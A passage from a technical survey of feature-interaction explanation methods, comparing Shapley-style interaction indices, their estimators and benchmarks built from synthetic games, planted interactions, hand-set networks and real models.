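Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that any assignment of outputs to sets is a sum of such terms. Adding and subtracting the outputs recovers the coefficients. For a pair T, the coefficient a_T is the second difference when all other features are absent.

Take a game of three features with a{1,2} = 2 and a{1,2,3} = 3. Its output is 2 when only features 1 and 2 are present, 5 when all three are present, and 0 otherwise. The second difference for features 1 and 2 is

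- v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 2 when feature 3 is absent;
- v({1,2,3}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({3}) = 5 when feature 3 is present.

The coefficient for features 1 and 2 together gives their interaction a size of 2, which is its value without feature 3. The other measures average this 2 with 5, the value when feature 3 is present, using different weights. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) gives these weighted averages for all three of the indices below.

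The Shapley interaction index gives the two cases equal weight, so it is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.

The Shapley Taylor index of order two assigns values to single features and pairs, using weights from random orderings of the three features. For the pair {1, 2}, it uses 5 when feature 3 comes first, which happens in a third of the orderings, and 2 otherwise, so the index is 2 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 3. Equivalently, it divides the three-way coefficient equally among the three pairs, so {1, 2} gets 1 in addition to its own coefficient of 2.

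Faith-Shap of order two fits values for single features and pairs, and their sums must match the game's outputs exactly when no feature or every feature is present. The term for {1, 2} is already a pair, so only the three-way term needs approximating. Give that term a coefficient of 1 for the moment. By symmetry, every single feature gets the same value b and every pair the same value c, and the exact match for the full set requires 3b + 3c = 1. With one feature present, the fitted output is b. With two present, it is 2b + c = b + 1/3. Both should be zero, and with three features Faith-Shap weights these errors equally, so it minimises

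b² + (b + 1/3)².

The minimum is at b = −1/6, which makes c = 1/2. The real coefficient is 3, so every pair gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and {1, 2} gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

| Set | Own coefficient | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor, order two | Faith-Shap, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
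| {1, 3} | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 11.5 | 5 | 5 |

### Why the indices differ

Four conditions determine the Shapley value for single features: adding two games adds their values, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature with no effect gets zero, and the values sum to the total output. Tsai and colleagues explain that when pairs of features also get values, these conditions leave many possible indices, so each index needs a further rule.

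The Shapley interaction index derives the values of larger sets from those of smaller ones, but does not meet the last condition. Its single-feature values already sum to 5, the full output, so adding the pair values brings the total above 5. The variant k-SII, which Oh used, keeps the pair values and lowers the single-feature values so that all the values sum to 5. In this game, k-SII gives the same values as Faith-Shap.

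The Shapley Taylor index credits terms of more than two features only to pairs, the highest order it reports here. Tsai and colleagues object that this gives the highest order too much and leaves little for the lower ones. Their own index, Faith-Shap, approximates the game better. It is off by 0.5 for all six sets of one or two features, a total squared error of 1.5, while the Shapley Taylor values are 1 too high for each of the three pairs, a total of 3. But Faith-Shap also gives every feature a negative value even though adding a feature never lowers the output, which many users would find hard to interpret. The unadjusted coefficients for single features and pairs are exactly right for every set except the full one, which is the prediction the user wants explained.

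The indices differ more for larger terms. The table shows what fraction of a term's coefficient each index adds to every pair inside the term. The Faith-Shap column follows from a formula in *InstaSHAP* (2025), which also confirms the 3.5 above.

| Features in the term | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor, order two | Faith-Shap, order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
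| 10 | 1/9 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

These differences can change how pairs are ranked. Suppose a game has a coefficient of 0.1 for one pair of features and a coefficient of 1 for a group of ten other features. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair within the group 0.11, which ranks it above the first pair. The other two indices give each pair within the group 0.02 and 0.05, which ranks it below the first pair.

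The tester therefore has to choose an index before testing on such a game. If the tester chooses the Shapley interaction index, the correct value for {1, 2} is 3.5, and an exact Shapley Taylor calculation is off by 0.5. The error is the same size if the two indices are swapped. The test measures how accurately a program computes the chosen index, not whether that index is the right explanation.

### Testing the estimators

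With 30 features there are about a billion sets, so programs have to estimate the indices from a sample of them. Fumagalli and colleagues generated 50 games of this size, each with 50 terms, and calculated the exact values from the coefficients. The estimators could evaluate at most 16,384 sets, one in every 65,536.

SHAP-IQ, the paper's own estimator, uses each evaluated set to update the scores of all pairs at once. It beat the specialised estimators for the Shapley interaction index, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap on these games. But the Faith-Shap estimator, which fits a regression, did better than SHAP-IQ on a language model, and the paper concludes that no estimator is best everywhere.

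The design of the games probably contributed to this result. Fumagalli and colleagues drew the size of each term uniformly from all possible sizes, so about nine in ten terms contain three or more features. A regression on single features and pairs fits such games poorly. They also drew every coefficient between 0 and 1, so all the true pair values are zero or positive, and the games cannot test whether an estimator gets the sign of a negative interaction right.

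Higher orders are harder to estimate as well as harder to find. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analyse the type of sampling that SHAP-IQ uses, with every set size equally likely. For the Shapley interaction index, they prove an upper bound on the variance of an estimate that is proportional to

n^(s − 1) / (number of sampled sets),

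where n is the number of features and s, which is at least two, is the order of the interaction. They also show that the bound cannot be much improved in general. If the number of features doubles, keeping the bound unchanged takes twice as many samples for pairs, four times as many for triples and eight times as many for groups of four.

Thies and colleagues avoid some of this computation by fitting a tree ensemble to the sampled outputs and calculating its interactions exactly. They can then use sampling to estimate the remaining error and add the estimate as a correction. For higher-order interactions, the correction can be noisy enough to make the result worse. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(s − 1).

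To compare errors across games, they use the relative squared error:

(sum of squared differences between estimated and true values) / (sum of squared true values).

In the small game, the true Shapley interaction values of the three pairs are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. If a program returns 3, 1.5 and 2, its relative squared error is

(0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / (12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25) = 0.03.

A program that returns zero for everything has an error of 1, and multiplying all the game's outputs by ten does not change the error. Unlike the ranking measures, this measure penalises wrong signs and sizes. Returning −3.5 for {1, 2}, with the other two values correct, gives an error of 2.9. But the largest values dominate the sum, so a program that returned 3.5, 0 and 0 would miss two of the three interactions and still have an error of only 0.27.

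### The games in shapiq

The software package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes a large collection of test games. The collection covers synthetic games and 11 applications of machine learning. In some applications, a game takes a set of input features and outputs a model's prediction. In others, it takes a set of training examples or random-forest trees and outputs the accuracy of a model built from them. There are 100 combinations of application, dataset and model, and variations in their settings bring the total to 2,042 games.

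For games with up to 16 members, Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every set of members, up to 65,536 per game, and stored the outputs. Anyone can use these outputs to calculate the exact value of an index and compare an estimate with it. For larger games, the exact values come from exact algorithms for decision trees or from the coefficients of the synthetic games.

In the games based on real data, the answer key contains the interactions that the trained model computes, including any it learned by mistake, rather than interactions that someone planted. A mismatch between a formula and a trained model therefore cannot distort the score. The estimators' ranking varies between the applications (discussed in a later section).

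The exact values still depend on how the game is defined. To calculate a prediction with a feature absent, the package has to replace that feature's value. It can draw replacements from the whole dataset or from rows that resemble the input in its remaining features. When features are correlated, these two methods produce games with different exact interactions, and an estimator can get a perfect score on either game.

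The package also contains 18 indices and related concepts from game theory. The accompanying paper warns that choosing the wrong one for an application can lead to misinterpretation, and suggests k-SII as a good default. In a synthetic experiment with a single planted interaction, explanations limited to small groups reproduced the game less accurately as the interaction included more features. Faith-Shap, which is designed to reproduce the game, improved with every increase in the allowed group size, while k-SII and Shapley Taylor did not always improve.

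### The same size with opposite logic

Even an agreed index, computed exactly, might not show how the features combine. The OR and AND cases from the first section, which share a value of −0.25, are small enough to write as games. Each input is high in half of the reference rows. The table gives the average output when the inputs in question are fixed and the others vary.

| Case | Neither fixed | Only x1 fixed | Only x2 fixed | Both fixed |
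|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both inputs high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, x1 high and x2 low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In both games, the coefficient of x1 is 0.25 and the coefficient of the pair is −0.25. There are only two features, so there are no higher-order terms to divide, and every index gives the pair the same value, −0.25, in both games. The games differ in the coefficient of x2, which is 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND.

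Oh uses this difference to label how a feature acts in a single prediction. The method compares the feature's effect alone, when its value is placed in reference rows, with its effect in context, when the other features have their values from the input. It then assigns one of six labels:

- inactive, if both effects are negligible;
- standalone, if the two effects are about the same;
- reversed, if they have opposite signs;
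- amplified, if the effect is larger in context;
- redundant, if the effect is smaller in context and the other features supply at least half of what is lost;
- gated, if the effect is smaller in context and the other features do not replace it.

In both cases above, x1 has an effect of 0.25 alone and zero in context. In the OR case, the other feature contributes 0.25, so x1 is redundant. In the AND case, the other feature contributes −0.25, so x1 is gated.

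Oh tested the labels on forests, boosted trees and networks trained on functions such as AND, OR and the gate described earlier. The function's logic determined the correct label for x1. The table shows the share of correct labels for each mechanism, including three ways of deriving labels from k-SII.

| Method | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
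| k-SII, values of x1 and the pair | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k-SII, also the sign of the other features' total | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| k-SII, also the sign of the true partner's value | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zeros show that the values of x1 and the pair cannot separate the two mechanisms, but they exaggerate the contrast with Oh's method. Guessing between "gated" and "redundant" would be right about half the time in these cases, which make up half of the test. This would raise the overall accuracy of the simplest k-SII version from 0.50 to about 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for Oh's method.

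Adding the sign of the other features' total raises k-SII to between 0.88 and 0.91, slightly above Oh's method, even though that sign does not identify the partner. The improvement therefore comes from comparing a feature with the rest of the input. Oh acknowledges that the labels do not depend on the method's own estimates. The same addition worked less well with TreeSHAP's interaction values, which gave the right label in only 40 per cent of the reversed cases.

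Some of the remaining errors probably come from the labelling rule, which can disagree with the answer key even when applied to the formula itself. For example, one gate outputs 3x1 when x2 is above 0.5 and zero otherwise, with an average output of 0.75. In a row with x1 = 0.2 and a low x2, fixing x1 alone lowers the average to 0.3, an effect of −0.45. When x2 is held at its low value, x1 has no effect because the gate is closed. The closed gate alone lowers the output by 0.75, which is more than the 0.45 reduction x1 no longer contributes, so the rule labels x1 redundant, while the answer key labels it gated.

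Half of the gated cases come from this function. If x1 is below its average in half of those, the rule mislabels about a quarter of all gated cases, which is close to the error rate of every version that can name the mechanism. The rule's answer is also defensible, because a low x1 and a closed gate each keep the output low, so either one is enough to explain a low output to a user.

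## Can interactions be planted in realistic data or built into a model?

Most synthetic tests use independent inputs and simple noise, which real data rarely have. Some researchers therefore start from real data and add an effect of known size. Others keep the data artificial but set a network's weights by hand, so training cannot change the function.

### Adding interactions to real answers

Statisticians call a dataset a plasmode if it keeps the structure of real data but contains a known effect. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) calls plasmode simulation an important tool in medical research, where it combines resampled health records with simulated data.

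*LLM GerryMandering* applies it to interactions, testing whether language models treat a combination of personal attributes differently from what the separate attributes predict. The researchers generated 10,000 Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Language models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, which also combine into nine scale scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. The tests cover 738 cells, where a cell is the group of personas that share two attribute values, such as all rich senior citizens.

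The benchmark takes answers from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B and removes the interactions from them. Suppose the average answer to an item is 3, a persona's six attributes shift it by 0.4 in total, and the model answered 4. The remaining 0.6 is the residual. The main procedure keeps 3.4 and adds the residual with a random sign, so the new answer is 4 or 2.8. If rich senior citizens had high residuals because of an interaction, the random signs cancel it, while the main effects and the amount of noise stay the same. The benchmark then plants an interaction by shifting the answers of every persona in a chosen cell by a set number of residual standard deviations.

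They report four scenarios:

- Likert-rounded: they round the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire.
- Single item: they plant the whole interaction in one item.
- Several in one pair: they plant several cells that belong to the same two attributes.
- Real pattern: they plant the combinations of gender identity and orientation that their own method had flagged in real answers.

The Addis method fits an additive regression to all six attributes and measures how far each cell's average answers lie from the prediction. It compares this distance with the distances in copies of the data whose residuals have random signs. Its closest competitor, per-item regression, tests each item or scale separately for an interaction. The table gives the power of both methods for two sizes of planted interaction, measured in residual standard deviations.

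| Scenario | Answers | Addis, size 0.5 | Per-item, size 0.5 | Addis, size 1 | Per-item, size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert-rounded | items | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Single item | items | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Several in one pair | scale scores | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Real pattern | scale scores | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Addis does worse when the whole interaction is in one item, because it measures a single distance across all the items. The paper acknowledges that the comparison on the real pattern is unfair, since Addis was used to select those cells.

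The benchmark mainly targets a rule, used in many audits, that flags a combination of attributes if it lies farther from the average than either attribute alone. If one attribute raises anxiety by 3 points and another raises depression by 4, a persona with both lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, so the rule flags it even though the effects add without interacting. When no interactions were planted, the rule falsely flagged an average of 66 cells per dataset, compared with 0.09 for Addis.

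Most of the rule's false reports came from its significance test, which compares the answers with data in which identity has no effect. With the same comparison data as Addis, the rule made false reports in only 2.7 per cent of datasets, but it found 32 per cent of the planted cells in the real pattern, compared with 84 per cent for Addis. The direction of the interaction explains much of this gap. In the example, an interaction of 1.5 points in the same direction as the combined shift increases the persona's distance from 5 points to 6.5, but one at a right angle increases it only to 5.2.

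### Interactions that nobody planted

Rounding creates interactions of its own. Suppose an item's underlying score is 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The paper therefore does not count a report as false if rounding alone moved the cell enough for Addis to be expected to notice. By this rule, Addis made a false report in 20 per cent of the rounded datasets with no planted interaction. Under the study's pre-registered rule, which counts every report as false, the figure is 40 per cent.

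Per-item regression made reports that counted as false in 99 per cent of the same datasets, but some of them may describe real departures. Rounding moves nearly every cell slightly, and a test of single items may find departures that Addis would miss, which are not exempt because the exemption depends on what Addis can detect.

Planting a shift in one cell also creates departures from additivity in other cells, because it changes the averages for both attributes. In a balanced table of three gender identities and four orientations, adding 1 to one cell leaves a departure of only 0.5 in that cell, and departures of −0.17 or −0.25 in the other cells of the same row or column. In the single-item scenario, per-item regression made a false report in 3.3 per cent of datasets with nothing planted, but when interactions of size 1 were planted, only 53 per cent of the cells it reported were planted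 ones. The others were probably in the same row or column as a planted cell, where the additive prediction really does fail.

The plasmode design ensures that the interaction is present in data with realistic noise and groups of unequal size. But the interaction is only in the table of answers, and no language model computed it, so finding it does not show that a method can find an interaction inside a model. Someone who trained a network on the altered data would still have to check whether the network had learned the interaction.

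Even a planted effect is known only if the software plants it correctly. Karim (2026), in *When bad adjustment looks good*, examined Plasmode 0.1.0, an R package for simulating medical studies. The package should base each simulated patient's probability of treatment on that patient's own characteristics, but it usually used another patient's probability without any warning. In one simulated cohort, this removed nearly all the confounding that the statistical methods were supposed to correct, so methods that deliberately ignored half of the relevant variables looked as unbiased as correct ones. With the error fixed, those methods' estimates of a risk difference were off by 0.10 to 0.11.

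Fixing that error exposed another. Karim planted a treatment effect of 0.693 on the log-odds scale and found 0.696 for the patients' original treatment, but only 0.017 for the simulated treatment that the package returns for analysis. A test with no planted effect could not have revealed this error. Designers of interaction benchmarks can similarly plant a large interaction and measure it in the generated data before testing any method.

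### A network whose interaction is visible

Designing the data does not determine what a network learns from it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the network's weights by hand, as well as designing the data.

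A network with two hidden units is enough to contain an interaction. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let c be either 0 or 1, and let the output be

max(x, 0) + 2·max(x + c − 1, 0).

When c is 0, the second unit outputs zero and the network returns x. When c is 1, the second unit outputs x and the network returns 3x. The second difference is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, the output weight of the second unit.

The interaction depends on the constant −1. If the constant were 0, the second unit would output x + c for every valid input, and the network would compute 3x + 2c, which has no interaction. Neural Interaction Detection ignores the constant, so it gives the pair a score of 2 in both networks. Nobody trained either network, so the error must come from the method.

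Zhang and colleagues use the same principle to detect colours. Three parts of their network each output 1 if the red, green or blue value of a pixel matches a target, and another unit computes

max(red match + green match + blue match − 2, 0).

The result is 1 only if all three match, so the unit contains a three-way interaction. A complete network of this kind has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights.

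### What XAI-Units found

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small networks with hand-set weights with matching datasets, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. In the interaction unit, a feature that is 0 or 1 determines the weight of a continuous feature, as c does for x above. On the XAI-Units documentation page *model.interaction_features*, these are the impacting and the impacted feature. The benchmark scores explanations that give each feature one number, so it tests how they handle interactions, not whether a method can detect interactions.

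Its answer key has to divide the interaction between the two features. It first sets x to zero and credits x with the whole change, then sets c to zero and credits c with any further change. In the small network with x = c = 1, this gives 3 to x and 0 to c. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives 2 to x and 1 to c, so even exactly computed Shapley values count as wrong against this answer key.

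The table shows mean squared errors for hand-set networks and for networks trained on the same data. In the "cancelling" unit, one feature can cancel the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature can be less reassuring if the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug.

| Method | Interaction, hand-set | Interaction, trained | Cancelling, hand-set | Cancelling, trained | OR, hand-set | OR, trained |
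|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| LIME, linear | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

Input times gradient multiplies each feature by the output's derivative at the input. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a line from a reference input. KernelSHAP and LIME fit a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs.

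On the interaction unit, Shapley value sampling has almost the same error on both kinds of network, as would be expected if most of the error came from the answer key. Integrated gradients is perfect on the hand-set networks but no better than Shapley value sampling on the trained ones. Their errors on the trained networks differ by 0.01, which is small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.07 over five trials.

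The perfect score also depends on the choice of weights. In the small network above, integrated gradients gives 2 to x and 1 to c, which would be wrong according to the answer key. The method's path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through fractional values of c, which never occur in the data. Two networks can agree on every valid input and still get different explanations because they differ between those inputs.

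Hand-set weights can also make a method look worse than it does on trained networks. The error of input times gradient on OR is about 50 times as large on the hand-set network as on a trained one. For the cancelling unit, Lee and colleagues suggest that their network reduces the relevant derivatives to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. They acknowledge that results on hand-set networks may not apply to real ones.

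Such networks are still useful for finding programming errors. In one test, some features could not affect the predicted probabilities, so their scores should have been zero. The widely used Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

### Weights unlike learned ones

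Setting a model's weights by hand ensures that the model computes the chosen formula, because there is no sample and no training. A test on such a model doesn't show whether an explanation method also works on trained weights.

The objection is familiar from research on transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a tool that converts readable programs into transformer weights, and acknowledges limits to their realism. *InterpBench* (2024) objects that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. Unlike trained networks, the converted ones also never store several features in the same units. *InterpBench* instead trains a transformer to follow a known internal circuit, so that the weights resemble ordinary ones. This adds some realism, but someone then has to check that the trained network follows the circuit.

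How much the objection matters depends on the explanation method. A method that only queries outputs cannot distinguish a hand-set network from the formula if the two agree on every input it tries. Testing such a method on the network therefore only repeats the test on the formula, and the network lacks the faint, accidental interactions of Oh's fitted models. Hand-set networks are most useful for testing methods that read weights or derivatives, but unrealistic weights are also most likely to mislead those methods.

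In one version of their network, Zhang and colleagues deliberately include extra channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the dataset, as a trained network might. This lets them test what happens when a method alters an image in ways the network was not designed to handle. In their view, their tests can show that a method is not faithful on every network of a given type, but none can show that it is, because a method that passes on one network may still fail on another.

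### Removing parts and watching the output

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer key from a trained model. They define the importance of a part of the input as

f(input) − f(input without that part).

Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak, a tail and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar input. They also turn the outlines into time series, which their classifier labelled correctly in only about 63 per cent of cases. The answer key is still valid because it records how each part affects the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

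The researchers scored nine explanation methods against this key, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. On a table with three features, the plain derivative scored 0.98 and the other methods between 0.56 and 0.78.

The derivative scores high largely because of how the table defines "removing" a feature. Removing a feature means lowering it by 0.01, which changes the output by roughly 0.01 times the derivative. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, but it measures a different change, from a reference of all zeros to the input.

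This design secures the link between the trained model and the explanation but leaves the earlier links untested.

The framework removes one part at a time, so it does not measure interactions and can miss important parts. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a bird has a certain beak, a certain tail or both, and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both, removing either part alone changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The second difference, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, reveals the interaction. With six parts, an answer key for all pairs would need 15 more removals per bird. The training images already include birds with more than one part missing, so such inputs would not be new to the network.

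## Does success on planted interactions predict faithful explanations of real networks?

To test directly whether the method that does best on F1–F10 also does best on real networks, researchers could rank a dozen interaction methods by their scores on planted functions and again by their faithfulness on a collection of real trained networks, then correlate the two rankings.

The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation. For n methods it is

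1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. With eight methods, this is one minus the sum of d² divided by 84. Suppose the best of eight methods on the planted functions comes fourth on a real network, and the other seven keep their order. The sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is 0.86. If the method comes last instead, the sum is 56 and the correlation is 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods reach 0.5 about one time in ten, so the test needs many methods or many networks.

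Ranking the methods by faithfulness is the difficult part, because the correct answers for a real network depend on how interaction is defined. It would be sensible to use several definitions and report a ranking for each. The test also needs to measure how well the ranking on one real network predicts the ranking on another, since planted functions are unlikely to predict it better.

Each study below does part of this, but none does all of it. They differ mainly in their criteria for success on a real model.

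### Exact scores for small real models

Fourteen features have only 16,384 subsets, so a computer can run a real model on all of them and calculate the model's Shapley interaction values exactly. Fumagalli and colleagues did this for DistilBERT, a small language model, on 50 film reviews of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 50 images divided into 14 regions each. They masked absent tokens and replaced absent regions with average values.

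The estimators were tested against the exact values, as they were against the known coefficients in the synthetic games with 30 features. The table shows whether SHAP-IQ or the specialised estimator for the index came closer to the exact values.

| Index | Language model | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | SHAP-IQ | SHAP-IQ |
| Shapley Taylor index | SHAP-IQ | SHAP-IQ |
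| Faith-Shap | specialised estimator | SHAP-IQ |

For two of the three indices, the winner on the synthetic games also won on the language model. The reversal for Faith-Shap is hard to interpret because the two tests differed in group size as well as in the source of the game. The language model test scored groups of three tokens, while the synthetic test scored pairs.

The specialised estimator for Faith-Shap fits a regression with one coefficient for every group of features up to the chosen size. It has 14 + 91 + 364 = 469 coefficients for the language model and 30 + 435 = 465 for the synthetic games, so the number of coefficients cannot explain the reversal. The share of subsets that the estimators could evaluate might explain it, since the largest budget covers every subset of the 14 features but only a tiny fraction of the subsets of the 30.

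Another possible cause is the form of the synthetic games, whose large terms suit such a regression poorly. If DistilBERT relies mostly on small groups of words, it is easier for the regression to explain, and synthetic games with smaller terms might have predicted the right winner.

Thies and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, over 54 datasets. Their estimator, ProxySHAP, is the tree-ensemble method described earlier, which can add a sampled correction. They compared it with ProxySPEX, previously the most accurate estimator with few evaluations, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the most accurate with many. ProxySHAP had the lowest error in both cases, often by orders of magnitude.

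Many of the tabular models being explained were boosted trees, and Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour ProxySHAP, which is built from trees. They therefore also tested it on a pretrained tabular network, language and vision transformers, graph neural networks and synthetic games. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on all of them, so a researcher who had seen only the synthetic games would have chosen a good estimator for the real networks too. However, an advantage of orders of magnitude is more likely to carry over than a narrow one, and agreement on the best estimator is weak evidence that the others would rank in the same order.

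The choice between ProxySHAP's variants depends on the game. Thies and colleagues base their advice about the sampled correction on the number of features, the order of the interaction and the number of evaluations, not on whether the interactions were planted. The ranking of the estimators also changed from one application to another among the games in the *shapiq* package. A synthetic game with 12 features may therefore be a worse guide to a real model with 60 features than a synthetic game with 60 would be.

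These comparisons measure faithfulness, because the correct answers come from the real model, but only for one index and one way of removing features. They rank programs that estimate the same quantity, whereas someone choosing between Neural Interaction Detection, the H-statistic and Archipelago is also choosing which quantity to estimate.

Exact values also require small inputs or special models. With 25 features there are 33.6 million sets, and Thies and colleagues did not evaluate every set for larger games. For tree ensembles and graph networks, they used faster exact algorithms. For CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, each explanation covered 60 to 72 image patches and caption tokens, and they had no exact values. They instead inserted and deleted parts of the input according to the explanation and measured how CLIP's output changed. ProxySHAP also did best here, but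 this measure applies to the explanation as a whole and cannot show whether the value for a particular pair is right.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

For larger models, one can use an explanation to predict the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, did this for explanations of single features. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature and added up the curves' values at each unseen input. They then measured what share of the variance in the model's predictions these sums reproduced. They fitted only an overall constant, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

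They compared four methods:

- partial dependence;
- accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up the changes in the output over small steps in a feature;
- SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for single features;
- LIME, which fits a linear model around each input.

Selbæk and Hammer's study uses both planted functions and real data, so it comes closer to a direct test than the others here, although it does not cover interaction scores. The nine synthetic designs have eight features and combine main effects with the planted interactions x1x2 + x3x4 + 0.8x5x6. In five of these designs, the features are independent and the interactions account for anywhere from none to three quarters of the signal's variance. The 13 real datasets include house prices, wine quality and spam. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, including neural networks.

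When features are independent, the sum of the partial-dependence curves is the best possible additive approximation to the model, so any other set of curves can beat it only by chance. SHAP scored lower than partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. But it scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by an average of 0.096.

The two methods performed almost equally well on the synthetic designs but very differently on real data. The difference of 0.005 on the independent designs was too small to justify picking either method, and a researcher who picked the winner there would have picked the worse method for nearly all the real datasets.

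Most of that difference concerns the size of the curves and not their shape. When Selbæk and Hammer fitted a weight to each curve before adding them up, the scores on the real datasets changed as follows:

| Explanation | Curves added as they are | Curves with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

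SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018. Part of the remaining lead could come from how Selbæk and Hammer made SHAP's curves. SHAP returns a separate score for each row, and they averaged these scores within 20 intervals of the feature. Unlike a partial-dependence curve, such an average can pick up effects of correlated features. As a check, they averaged the model's own predictions in the same way, without using an explanation method. These curves scored 0.781, lower than both partial dependence and SHAP. Averaging alone therefore does not produce SHAP's score, but it could still contribute to the 0.018 lead.

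The partial-dependence curves probably scale poorly because the features are correlated, and a smooth model can return extreme predictions for combinations of values that seldom occur in the data. The results on synthetic data with correlated features support this. At a correlation of 0.85, fitting the weights raised the score of partial dependence by 59 per cent for neural networks, but by only 4 per cent for random forests. With independent features, fitting the weights hardly changed the score for neural networks.

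Planted functions with correlated inputs could therefore have revealed the problem, but F1–F10 could not, because their inputs are independent. The real difference may also be larger than reported, since Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which partial dependence failed very badly for one model.

This test leaves out the model's interactions. One could extend it by adding a table of residuals for each reported pair, as in the first section, and measuring how much more of the model's variance the new sum reproduces. The score would depend on what the model computes, not on real outcomes or human opinion. The lists compared would need to be the same length, because a list of all pairs would usually score well. The score would also favour methods that look for averaged interactions, and would give no credit for finding a pair whose interaction cancels out on average. Selbæk and Hammer also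 note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and that selecting the pairs that matter brings back the fitting their method is meant to avoid.

### Predicting the outcome instead of the model

A more common check on real data is whether the reported interactions help predict the outcome. Tsang and colleagues use this check to choose the cutoff for Neural Interaction Detection. Gao and Sun use predictive gain to test LENS on 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs.

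They first fit an additive model, then add each reported pair's residual table from the boosted trees and fit one coefficient per table. The table below shows the Poisson deviance on new policies, averaged over five random splits of the data. Poisson deviance is a standard measure of error for claim counts, and lower is better.

| Predictor | About 184,000 policies per model | 20,000 policies per model |
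|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.31285 | 0.31587 |
| With the pairs LENS reports | 0.30950 | 0.31318 |
| With the same number of pairs, chosen by strength | 0.31019 | 0.31414 |
| With all 36 pairs | 0.30912 | 0.31432 |
| Boosted trees | 0.30536 | 0.31747 |

With the larger samples, LENS reported 12 pairs on average. These gave 90 per cent of the improvement that all 36 pairs gave (85 to 96 per cent in the separate splits), which is a good result for a list a third as long. But all 36 pairs close only half of the gap between the additive model and the trees, and the 12 pairs close 45 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure does not mean that the list explains 90 per cent of what the trees do beyond main effects. The rest of the gap may come from higher-order interactions, or from tables and curves that do not match the trees closely enough.

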